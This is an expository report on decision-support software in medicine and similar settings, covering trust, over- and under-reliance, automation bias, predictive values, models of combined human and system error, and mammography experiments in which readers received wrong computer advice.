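# Decision-Support Systems That Offer Judgments in Medicine and Other High-Consequence Settings: User Trust, Reliance and Assurance

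## What these systems are and where they are used

This report covers decision-support systems, meaning software that offers a judgment on a particular case, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommended action, while a person makes the decision. Radiologists read mammograms on which software has already marked suspicious spots. Hospital nurses receive alerts that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some judges see a risk score before deciding on bail, and some social workers see one before deciding whether to investigate a report of child neglect. The person remains responsible for the decision, so whether a system helps or harms depends on how often it is right and on when its users follow it.

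### Judgments, calculations and autonomous action

Medicine has a broader term, clinical decision support, which *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?* (Nystrom, 2020) defines as computerised systems that assist decisions about an individual patient. Much of what the term covers involves no judgment. If a program calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight, a nurse who doubts the answer can check it within a minute by redoing the sum. Nobody can check a 34% risk of sepsis that way. Whether the patient develops sepsis becomes clear only hours later, and even then a single outcome cannot show that the estimate was wrong. Some tools can be checked only in part. A doctor using a heart-risk calculator can redo the arithmetic but has to trust the weights given to age, blood pressure and cholesterol.

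Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, makes a similar distinction. Laboratory analysers and bedside monitors supply data for the clinician to interpret, whereas current AI systems supply an interpretation, which enters the clinician's deliberation directly. Nystrom adds that such tools change the job. A monitor that plots vital signs helps the clinician see more clearly, rather like a microscope, while a diagnostic system takes over part of the work and leaves the clinician to watch and evaluate its output. For this reason Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, suggests treating decision support as a kind of automation, meaning any device that takes over all or part of a function that a person performed or could perform. Much of the vocabulary below comes from psychologists who studied automation in cockpits and control rooms.

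An autonomous system acts without a person. Sánchez describes one that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, it correctly identified 87.2% of those with retinal disease and 90.7% of those without it, and no specialist re-read the images at the point of care. No reader's habits can affect the results of such a system, but when a doctor can overrule the software, the doctor's habits matter as much as the software does.

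In practice, there is no sharp boundary between decision support and autonomous systems. The US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), published a discussion paper in August on devices that use generative AI, software that composes new text or images. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the agency is considering whether to rate such devices by their degree of autonomy and the harm a wrong output could cause, with functions ranging from producing a health risk score to prescribing medication. A second legal briefing, Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, notes that the agency also thinks informing and directing a user may be two ends of a continuum. User behaviour matters too, because a system is effectively autonomous if a doctor approves every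 recommendation within two seconds.

### From diagnostic programs to language models

The best-known early diagnostic programs date from the 1970s. At Leeds, Tim de Dombal and his colleagues used probability theory to rank the likely causes of acute abdominal pain. At Stanford, researchers built MYCIN, which applied several hundred hand-written rules to choose antibiotics for serious infections. It never went into routine clinical use. Doctors typed their findings into programs like these and waited for an answer. In a 1990 article that Nystrom cites, Miller and Masarie called this the "Greek Oracle" model and declared its demise.

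The next systems offered judgments without being asked. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software examines every medical image that passes through it and marks suspected abnormalities. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's web page, gives 1998 as the year of the first radiology entry on the FDA's list of AI devices, a CAD product named ImageChecker. Once patient records became electronic, hospital risk alerts also ran unprompted. The software recalculates a patient's risk as new measurements arrive and interrupts a nurse or doctor when the risk crosses a threshold. Gaps and misclassifications in the record carry over into these alerts, as Nystrom points out, and one deployed sepsis model distinguished poorly between ill and well patients when outside researchers tested it.

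Meyer also points to research outside medicine, on algorithms that support decisions about bail or child welfare. The judges or caseworkers who receive these scores often have less training in probability than doctors.

The newest of these systems are language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions or comment on notes in ordinary language. Unlike a mammography system, which does one task on one kind of image, a language model accepts any question a clinician types, and it may answer the same question differently from one day to the next. A doctor can also use one on a phone without the hospital having bought or validated it.

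### How many systems and how many users

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices is the usual measure of how widely medical AI has spread. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed the whole list, which held 1,614 authorisations up to the end of June 2026. Many were for successive versions of the same products, and grouping these left 1,195 devices. The FDA authorised 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries.

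The figure includes some systems that offer no judgments and leaves out some that do. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines with built-in AI, and some AI functions of this kind only reconstruct an image or reduce its noise, without making a judgment about the patient. The FDA compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and says that it is not exhaustive. The list also does not show whether anyone uses a device, since authorisation only permits its sale.

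By one expert's count, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a language model by September 2026 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). Clinicians use language models nonetheless, but the only evidence of how much comes from surveys.

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US doctors in January and early February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives the share who use AI in their practices as 81%, but the full report labels that figure "awareness or use". It includes 72% who had built at least one AI application into their practice and 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered, so 72% is the safer figure for use. The most common application was summarising medical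 research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Assistive diagnosis, the application closest to a system that offers judgments, was at 17%, up from 12%.

The association did not ask specifically about language models. Companies with a commercial interest have asked more directly, and their figures are higher. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, 52% of doctors and 44% of nurses report using generative AI every day; the company sells an AI search tool to clinicians. *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, from the market-research firm EMARKETER, ranks the general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT first among doctors' AI tools, at 83%, ahead of OpenEvidence, a product made for clinicians, at 36%. It lists answers about specific, complex patient cases among the main purposes. The 17% for assistive diagnosis may well be too low,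 because a doctor who asks a chatbot to "summarise the guidance" for a particular patient is getting something close to a recommendation. Regular use of language models now seems common among US doctors, but it is much less clear how much of that use shapes decisions about individual patients.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a user's belief or attitude that the system can be depended on. A nurse trusts a sepsis alert if she expects the patients it flags to be ill. *Reliance* is acting on the system's output. The nurse relies on the alert when she calls a doctor because of it. Either can easily occur without the other. A nurse who thinks the alerts are worthless may still call every time because hospital policy requires it, and a colleague who thinks highly of them may be too busy to respond.

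*Over-reliance* means following the system when it is wrong. For example, a family doctor photographs a melanoma, the software classes it as harmless, and she sends the patient home. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring the system when it is right, as when a radiologist dismisses a CAD mark on a cancer as a shadow.

How often people use a system does not show whether they rely on it too little or too much. Meyer cites a review in which clinicians used the available decision support in only 34.2% of the events where they could have. If much of the unused advice was wrong or told them what they already knew, they were right to ignore it, so the low rate alone does not establish under-reliance. General attitudes to algorithms do not settle the question either. Meyer notes that some experiments have found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to avoid advice from an algorithm when people would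 accept similar advice from a person, while others have found a preference for the algorithm.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes an antibiotic that the system recommends even though the chart in front of him records an allergy to it. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a pharmacist who is used to seeing alerts about dangerous drug interactions may dispense two drugs without looking them up because the database lacks that pair and no alert appears. Automation bias is a habit, whereas over-reliance is an event, so a pharmacist who has stopped checking shows the bias even on the many days when no alert is needed and nobody is harmed. If the habit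 lasts long enough, she may also lose the ability to check for interactions herself. This loss of unaided ability after working with a system is called *deskilling*. Another example is an endoscopist who finds fewer polyps with the software switched off than she did before she first used it.

The usual goal is *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is, both overall and on the kind of case at hand. Matching trust to the kind of case is harder. Suppose a mammography system is excellent at finding calcium deposits but poor at finding masses in dense breast tissue. A radiologist with calibrated trust gives great weight to its marks for deposits but searches dense tissue for masses as if the system were absent. A radiologist who knows only the system's average accuracy and applies it to every case will trust the system too little on deposits and too much on masses.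 Sánchez describes how a doctor with calibrated trust might work. The doctor first works out what the illness might be, only then looks at the system's answer, weighs it with the other evidence, and checks further whenever it differs from their own. Sánchez presents this as one end of a continuum and does not claim to have observed a class of clinicians who work this way.

### What a flag is worth

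To calibrate their trust, users need to know how reliable the system is. Developers usually quote *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that the system catches, and *specificity*, the share of healthy or harmless cases that it correctly passes. Both measure how often the system is right when the patient's true condition is already known. A radiologist who sees a flag doesn't know the true condition and needs the *positive predictive value*, the share of flags that are right, which depends heavily on how rare the disease is.

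If 5 of 1,000 women at a screening clinic have breast cancer, a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will flag, on average, 4.5 of the 5 women with cancer (90%) and 99.5 of the 995 healthy women (10%).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Healthy | 99.5 | 895.5 | 995 |
| Total | 104 | 896 | 1,000 |

Of the 104 flags, 4.5 are right, or about 4%, even though many people would describe the system as "90% accurate". A user who follows every flag calls back about 100 healthy women for further tests. If the user instead ignores all the flags because most are false, 4.5 of the 5 cancers are dismissed with them. Both responses are mistaken, because a flag raises a woman's chance of cancer nearly ninefold, from 0.5% to 4.3%, which is enough to justify looking at the image again but not to tell her that she has cancer.

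In the unflagged column, which matters just as much, only 0.5 of 896 women have cancer, or about 1 in 1,800. The *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged results that are correct, is therefore above 99.9%. A reader who stops searching unflagged images will go a very long time before a missed cancer gives them reason to start again, so errors of omission develop easily.

Small changes in specificity greatly change the share of flags that are right. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, readers with AI support correctly passed 98.5% of healthy women. If the system in the example had that specificity, it would flag 15 healthy women instead of 99.5, and about 23% of its flags would be right. Changing the mix of patients has an even larger effect. Researchers often test a system on an *enriched test set*, which is chosen to contain far more disease, or far more system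 errors, than occur in practice. If half the women in the set have cancer, 90% of the original system's flags are right. A radiologist who learns to follow flags on such a set will follow them too readily in the clinic, where far fewer are right.

Even the correct predictive value describes only the system, but patients receive the decision of a person who has seen its output. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reports, the language model GPT-4 scored 92% on written diagnostic cases when it worked alone. Doctors with access to it scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by doctors without it. There is also little evidence on how these systems affect patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked devices on the FDA's list to registered trials and publications and found three with an evaluation of outcomes such as death,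 illness or readmission. The search may have missed studies that do not name the device, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the conclusion that such evaluations are rare.

A hospital, court or agency considering such a system can usually obtain its sensitivity and specificity. It seldom has comparable figures on how often its own staff follow the system when it is right, how often they follow it when it is wrong, and whether they still search when it flags nothing. This leaves open what an institution must know about the users before it deploys the system.

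## Theory: how reliance changes the errors of user and system together

In the early 2000s, a group at the Centre for Software Reliability at City University London worked out how a system's accuracy combines with its users' behaviour to produce errors. Reliability engineers predict how often a machine will fail from the failure rates of its components, and the City group treated a radiologist and a CAD program as two components of one whole. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, gave a formula for the share of cancers that the pair misses:

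> P(miss) = P(system catches) × P(user misses | system catches) + P(system misses) × P(user misses | system misses)

The vertical bar means "given that". The last factor is the *conditional miss rate*, which rises when users rely too much on the absence of a warning from the system. An equation of the same form describes false alarms in healthy patients.

The formula follows from the rules of probability and assumes nothing about how the user works. Strigini and colleagues had first considered a more optimistic model, based on the procedure that CAD's designers intended. In that procedure, the reader searches the images without the system's marks, then looks at the marks and examines any marked spot she had overlooked. Under this model, a cancer would be missed only if both reader and system overlooked it, and the marks could only add to what the reader had found. The group dropped the model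 because nothing in a clinic forces readers to follow the procedure, and because a reader may judge a spot differently after the system has marked it.

### A worked example

Suppose a system catches 90% of cancers. A reader working alone misses 10% of the cancers the system would catch and 50% of those it would miss. The table covers 1,000 women with cancer.

| | Missed among the 900 the system catches | Missed among the 100 the system misses | Total missed |
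|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 90 | 50 | 140 (14.0%) |
| With the system, same vigilance | 72 | 50 | 122 (12.2%) |
| With the system, more reliance | 72 | 70 | 142 (14.2%) |

The marks help the reader with the 900, where her miss rate falls from 10% to 8% and 18 more women get a correct result. If she searches unmarked images as carefully as before, the marks have no other effect. If she starts to treat the absence of a mark as reassurance and her conditional miss rate rises from 50% to 70%, she misses 20 more women among the other 100 and does slightly worse overall than with no system. The break-even point is 68%, where 18 extra misses cancel the 18 extra catches.

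The break-even point depends heavily on the system's sensitivity. If the system caught only 80% of cancers and the reader's other rates stayed the same, a rise in the conditional miss rate from 50% to 58% would cancel the benefit. At 97% sensitivity, the system would reduce misses even if the reader overlooked every cancer it failed to mark. Reliance can do less harm when the system is better, but Strigini and colleagues warn that a better system may also make users less attentive.

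Improving the software can also achieve only so much. Even with a perfect system, this reader would miss 8% of cancers because she sometimes dismisses a correct mark, and reducing that figure would require a change in the reader.

The two miss rates with the system, 8% and 70%, differ by 62 points, but the system's influence doesn't account for the whole difference. The reader's unaided rates already differed by 40 points, because the cancers that the system misses are also harder for her. For this reason, Strigini and colleagues, who call the gap between the two rates an "importance index", suggest regarding it as a mere "coherence index". To measure reliance, researchers have to compare the conditional miss rate with readers' unaided miss rate on the same cancers. Ordinary trials contain few system misses for this comparison. The British CAD trial that the City group drew on had about 16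 among its 180 cases, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues ran their own experiments, reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004).

### Why errors coincide

A second opinion is worth most when the two opinions go wrong on different cases. If reader and system in the example erred independently, both would miss 14% of 10% of the cancers, or 14 in 1,000. In fact both miss 50. In general, for a reader and a system that examine the same images separately:

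> P(both miss) = P(system misses) × P(user misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the same cases are difficult for both the reader and the system. Here it is 3.6 percentage points. It would be zero if their errors were independent. A buyer should hope for a negative covariance, which would mean that the system does best on the cases the reader is most likely to get wrong.

We can expect user and system errors to be positively correlated because some cases are hard for both. A faint mass in dense tissue, for example, offers little contrast to either a radiologist or an algorithm that looks for contrast. Design can also make their errors coincide. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on the risks and benefits of CAD, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues argue that a tool built to reproduce the behaviour of human experts will tend to help most reliably where experts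 need it least. In the British trial data, they found that the system missed most of the cancers that unaided readers also missed.

Strigini and colleagues use an invented example, with magnitudes they consider realistic, to show what this means for a developer. They divide cancers into easy and difficult ones.

| | Share of cancers | System misses | Reader misses when system catches | Reader misses when system misses |
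|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Together, the reader and the system miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the system's miss rate tenfold on easy cancers raises its overall sensitivity from 89.6% to 95.3%, but lowers the pair's miss rate only to 18.7%, because readers find most easy cancers whether or not the system marks them. A tenfold cut on difficult cancers raises the system's sensitivity only to 93.3%, but lowers the pair's miss rate to 17.1%, about eight times the improvement. A hospital that chose between these upgrades by the system's sensitivity would therefore choose the one that prevents fewer missed cancers.

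The same table helps apply trial results to a clinic. In a test set where 20% of the cancers were difficult, the pair would miss 23.5% of the cancers. An analyst who knew the rates for each class could reweight them to match the clinic's patients. This correction works only if the readers' own rates stay the same. They may not, because readers who expect half the images to show cancer probably search differently from readers who expect one in 200.

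### How a user comes to miss more

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes three ways a reader can make an error of omission. It argues that complacency, where the user stops looking, is too simple an explanation for a rising conditional miss rate, though it is the usual one. A reader may cut her search short. She may search fully, find a suspicious spot, and then dismiss it because the system did not mark it, although the instructions for CAD forbid this. Or she may raise her threshold for acting on her own judgment. Without a system, she would recall a woman with a moderately suspicious shadow, to be safe. When she knows that the system's marks are still to come, she provisionally passes the case and waits to see whether a mark appears.

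This last habit is hard to detect because the system affects the reader's judgment before it produces any output on the case. She never changes a "recall" to "no recall" after seeing the output, so she breaks no rule and the habit does not appear in a log of her changed decisions.

Radiologists are sometimes right to treat a missing mark as evidence against cancer. Suppose a radiologist thinks that a doubtful shadow has a 10% chance of being cancer, and the system leaves it unmarked. If the system marks 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless shadows, the chance falls to about 1%. But if the system marks only half of the cancers that look like this one, the chance falls only to about 6%. A radiologist who recalls women above a 5% risk should then recall this one, but would pass the case if she assumed the 90% rate. Coincident errors make this mistake common, because a missing mark is often least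 informative in the cases where she most wants help. Alberdi and colleagues doubt the standard instruction to disregard missing marks, because following it means discarding real information. Experts may be unable to follow it anyway, since much of their pattern recognition is involuntary.

Users can make errors with a system without relying on its judgments. Software tuned to catch nearly everything produces many false marks, and dismissing them takes time and leaves a reader less attention for the rest of the image. She may then miss a cancer even though she accepted none of the system's marks, so training her to be more sceptical would not help.

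Calling operators "complacent" also blames them, and the psychologist Neville Moray objected that the problems often lie in the automation. Wickens and Dixon proposed that busy operators knowingly depend on an imperfect aid to save effort for other tasks. The remedy depends on which account is right. A warning may correct a mistaken belief about the system, but a nurse with twelve patients who already knows that the alerts are imperfect needs more time.

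### How trust grows and falls

Whether a user treats silence as evidence depends partly on her trust in the system. Psychologists first studied this kind of trust in simulated factories. Muir adapted theories of trust between people to operators and their machines. In experiments that tested her model, operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced that trust, including faults that did not harm the output.

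John Lee, working with Moray, followed the changes over time in his University of Illinois thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could switch between manual and automatic control. Their trust changed with experience, and a fault affected it over several trials. Their use of the automatic controllers corresponded to their trust combined with their confidence in their own manual control, rather than to trust alone. This suggests that two doctors who trust a system equally may rely on it differently, because one is more confident in her own diagnosis.

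Operators in such a plant see a fault within minutes, but in screening a missed cancer may come to light years later, or in another hospital. In the screening clinic described earlier, the system misses one cancer in every 2,000 women. Strigini and colleagues doubt that readers see enough of these misses to notice a change in the rate. The theory that trust corrects itself through experience depends on feedback that many clinical users never get.

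Alberdi and colleagues consider it over-optimistic to assume, as advocates of decision support often do, that users learn a tool's strengths and weaknesses with practice. They argue that practice teaches a reader that the system can fail, but also that it is nearly always right when it flags nothing. She learns to recognise its failures mainly on cases that she can judge well herself, where she needs it least. Experience may therefore increase her reliance on the system in cases where she is less able to spot its errors, though Alberdi and colleagues present this as a conjecture and their evidence was inconclusive.

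In a 1997 article, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its terms for how the use of automation goes wrong. *Misuse* is over-reliance, *disuse* is under-reliance, and *abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people left in charge. A hospital that installs an alert and cuts the staff who used to check for the same problem has arguably committed abuse, even if no nurse over-relies on the alert.

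Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, asked what makes trust appropriate. They argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for the user to understand the automation fully, which describes most clinical AI. Besides calibration, they distinguish two properties of trust:

- *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a sepsis alert's sensitivity drops from 90% to 60% after a software update and the nurses' trust barely changes, their trust has low resolution.
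- *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. (It has nothing to do with the specificity of a diagnostic test.) A doctor whose trust is specific might believe a system's reading of chest X-rays taken standing up and doubt its reading of those taken in bed.

The radiologist in the earlier example trusts the system equally on calcium deposits and on dense tissue, so her trust lacks specificity. Her conditional miss rate can be high even if her trust matches the system's average performance. Lee and See's account implies that telling her the system's overall accuracy in a training session will do little to help.

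### Aversion and appreciation

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) summarises two well-known studies of how people rely on algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people under-rely on algorithms after watching them err, which is called *algorithm aversion*. Logg and colleagues showed in 2019 that people may also do the opposite and rely on algorithmic advice more than on human judgment, which is called *algorithm appreciation*.

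Timing explains much of the difference between findings of appreciation and findings of aversion. In research reviewed by Alberdi and colleagues, people initially tended to trust an automated aid whatever its reliability, but their trust and reliance dropped sharply once they noticed errors. The drop was smaller when someone explained why the errors occurred. Appreciation is therefore more likely in a new user who has seen no mistakes, and aversion in one who has just seen an obvious mistake. The stakes may matter too. In one of six studies reviewed in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), trust in AI advice fell relative to trust in human advice when the risk was high, although reliance changed less.

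*The dynamics of trust*, which reports two simulated process-control experiments, found the same relationship between trust and handing over tasks when the partner was a person, but it was weaker.

If visible errors drive aversion, one user can show both tendencies towards the same system. A screening radiologist sees the system raise false alarms all day but almost never sees it miss a cancer. The theory predicts that she will discount its flags but trust it when it flags nothing. If engineers respond to complaints by reducing false alarms, she may pay attention to the flags again, but the change will not make her search the unflagged images.

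### Measuring appropriate reliance

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing what users do. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that Fike and colleagues review, participants who saw an AI adviser make errors lowered their stated trust more than their reliance. Most recent experiments measure reliance directly by having the participant decide, see the system's advice, and decide again. When the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes.

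| First decision | Advice | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct change of mind | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Correct refusal | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in the upper row where the user changes to the right answer. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in the lower row where the user keeps the right answer. A user who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both.

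These ratios measure something different from accuracy. Suppose a doctor gets 40 cases in the upper row and 20 in the lower. She changes her mind on 30 of the 40 and keeps her answer on 8 of the 20, so her ratios are 75% and 40%. By following the advice, she has corrected 30 decisions and spoiled 12, a net gain of 18. A colleague who copies the system every time has ratios of 100% and 0% and a net gain of 20. He ends up more accurate without having judged anything, but his advantage lasts only while the system performs well. With the same ratios but 20 chances to benefit and 40 to be misled, he would have a net loss of 20 correct decisions and she would have a net loss of 9.

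Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that used measures of this kind and found little agreement on which to use. Ten used the two ratios. Ten looked only at whether the final decision matched right or wrong advice, which counts users as relying on the system even if they would have given the same answer without it. Eight reported how often users agreed with the system and eight how often they switched answers, but neither figure shows whether the user was right to do so. Thirteen specifically measured over-reliance, and only eight measured under-reliance.

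The experiments also differ from professional practice. In 20 of the 22, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven used simulated advice instead of a working AI system. Most recorded single encounters, so they could not show how reliance changes over months. Most also used tasks with one right answer, where the user could accept or reject the advice. This design fits a recall decision but fits a risk score much less well, because reliance on a score is a matter of degree, as Lee and See point out about automation generally. For numerical advice, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance between the user's first estimate and the system's that the user moves. A nurse who puts a patient's sepsis risk at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 30% has given the score a weight of one quarter. The measure does not show whether that was too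 much or too little.

Two further problems follow from the City group's theory, and both bear directly on medical use. First, the ratios leave out every case in which the first decision and the advice were both wrong, because the user had no correct answer to move to or defend. This excludes coincident errors, which made up 50 of the reader's 140 unaided misses in the worked example. Second, 20 of the 22 experiments made participants commit to an answer before seeing the advice. That forces them to search, which suppresses the first route to an error of omission. It also treats the first answer as unaided, although a reader who has raised her threshold because she expects help has already been influenced. Only a comparison with people who expect no help would show this effect, so good scores in a two-step experiment offer limited reassurance about a clinic where the marks are on the screen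 from the start.

### When no correct answer is available

All of these measures require knowing the right answer. For a suspected cancer, a biopsy supplies it. Checking a risk score takes a large group of patients. If about a third of those scored at 34% develop sepsis, users have some reason to trust the next score of 34%. Many recommendations can't be checked in either way. When a language model recommends physiotherapy over surgery for an elderly woman's knee, nobody can see how she would have fared with the treatment she didn't have, and there may be no group of similar patients who received the same advice.

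Vardi and Sedoc propose judging such a recommendation by how far it survives changes to the question. They use four levels of test to estimate its *epistemic warrant*, the range of circumstances over which it has support. For the knee, the tester would first put the same question to the model repeatedly, then reword it or swap the order of the two treatments. If the preference changes at either step, the recommendation has no warrant. Next the tester would add plausible details, such as that the woman takes blood thinners or lives alone. If some of these details change the advice, its warrant is conditional, and the doctor has learned which facts to check before acting on it. If the advice holds, the tester would move to related situations, such as a younger patient or a different joint. The warrant is basic if the advice changes there and strong if it still holds.

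Tests of the method used choices between two options. On 40 questions that experts had sorted in advance by how much warrant an answer should have, five of six models showed the expected order with statistical support. On a separate set of 100 questions, independent human judges agreed more with recommendations that had stronger warrant, significantly so for six of seven models. The models' stated confidence did not capture the same information, and a model can give an answer with stated certainty and then reverse it when the options are swapped.

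This evidence supports the tests as a measure of stability, but a stable recommendation can still be wrong. A model that learned an outdated treatment guideline will repeat it under every rewording. Human agreement is a limited check on such errors, because the judges may have learned the same guideline, in which case their errors coincide with the model's. Vardi and Sedoc do not claim that warrant establishes correctness, and they leave the choice of "reasonable" variations to judgment. The tests are more useful for rejecting advice than for accepting it. A doctor has good reason to set a recommendation aside if it changes when the two treatments are listed in the opposite order, but if it stays the same, she still has to ask whether it is right for her patient.

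## Experiments that test users with wrong advice

Researchers can test how well people judge a system's advice by deliberately giving them wrong advice. The method comes from aviation psychology. In a 1999 article, Skitka reported how students on a simulated flight-monitoring task responded when a computer aid gave wrong advice or failed to report an event. A 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues, cited by Sánchez, documented automation bias in clinical decision support.

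These experiments measure different effects depending on the comparison they use. Researchers can compare a doctor's score under wrong advice with her score under no advice to learn whether she would have done better without the system. If they compare it with her score under correct advice, the difference also includes any improvement from the correct advice. Some researchers have attributed the same wrong advice to a human colleague to test whether it matters that a machine produced it.

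### Cancers that the software had missed

Alberdi and colleagues made the first comparison. They obtained 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer, from the manufacturer of the program tested in the British CAD trial. The program had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and marked nothing on 9. Twenty readers from that trial read the set with CAD's output and recalled 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial itself. To find out whether the cases were just hard, the group asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without CAD, and they recalled 68%.

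| CAD's output on the cancer | Number of cancers | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| No marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Across both kinds of CAD miss, readers with CAD missed about 61% of the cancers and unaided readers missed 43%. The theory requires this comparison of conditional and unaided miss rates, and the 18-point gap is an estimate of how much reliance on CAD raised the miss rate. None of the 20 readers with CAD recalled either of two unmarked cancers, although six unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other.

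Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers later looked again at all 30, knowing where each cancer was. Based on their comments, the researchers classed six cancers as probably undetectable on film. Leaving these out narrows the gap on unmarked cancers only slightly, from 25 points to 21 (33% with CAD and 54% without).

A more serious weakness is that the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. They decided on an unaided group only after seeing the first results, and they recruited new people for it so that nobody would remember the films. The unaided readers may therefore have been readier to recall women in general. Two differences hint at this, though both could be due to chance. Readers with CAD also did worse on the cancers that CAD had marked correctly, where the marks should have helped, and they recalled fewer healthy women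 (10% against 14%). A general reluctance to recall could explain much of their deficit on wrongly marked cancers too. It explains the deficit on unmarked cancers less well, because that was nearly three times as large as on correctly marked ones, although some increase would be expected on cases that leave readers in doubt. The group with CAD did not look weaker by qualification either, since 12 of its 20 members were radiologists, against 6 of the 19 unaided readers.

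Several readers did not notice how badly the program was performing. Of the ten (out of 20) who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, although the proportion had roughly doubled to two-thirds. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting. The researchers had made the change hard to spot by keeping the number of correctly marked cancers close to that in the earlier sets. In effect, they tested readers who had learned to trust a fairly sensitive system and then used a much worse one, as might happen in a clinic after a faulty software update.

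Testing the same readers twice avoids comparing unmatched groups. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from England's breast screening service, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers judged 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the system. The readers were therefore a much weaker check on the system's misses when using it than their unaided results would suggest.

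The system had also put false marks on the images of 14 of the 20 healthy women. Unaided, the readers correctly passed only 21% of these women, whose images evidently looked suspicious to people as well. They passed 39% when they could see the system's marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the full paper, describes a healthy woman whom six of the 10 readers wanted to recall when they read unaided. Only two wanted to recall her when they saw the system's three false marks on her images.

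These results fit the prediction that readers discount a system's flags but trust it when it flags nothing. However, every reader did the unaided round first, which allows another explanation. If readers were less likely to recall women in the second round, their sensitivity would have fallen and their specificity would have risen, with or without the system. Taib and colleagues could have ruled this out by having half the readers start with the system.

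The eye-tracking data may help explain why readers missed more cancers with the system. On the cancers that the system had missed, readers' eyes settled on a point 0.44 times a second with the system and 0.47 times without it, a small change given that sensitivity fell by 32 points. This suggests that most readers kept searching but judged what they saw differently, perhaps taking the missing mark as evidence that a doubtful shadow was harmless. However, a reader's eyes can move at the usual rate without ever looking at the tumour.

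### Gains and losses hidden in an average

The British CAD trial, which had a smaller share of system misses, found no significant effect of CAD on readers' sensitivity or specificity. Readers might have ignored the marks, or gains for some readers might have cancelled losses for others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* to test the second possibility. The trial's 50 readers had each judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with CAD and once without, in random order.

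In the reanalysis, the researchers measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured a reader's *discriminating ability* as her unaided sensitivity plus specificity, minus one. Someone who recalls 80% of women with cancer and 20% of healthy women scores 0.6, and someone who recalls women at random scores zero. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers then fitted two regression models to estimate the probability that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty with CAD and without it. The difference between the two probabilities was the estimated impact of CAD.

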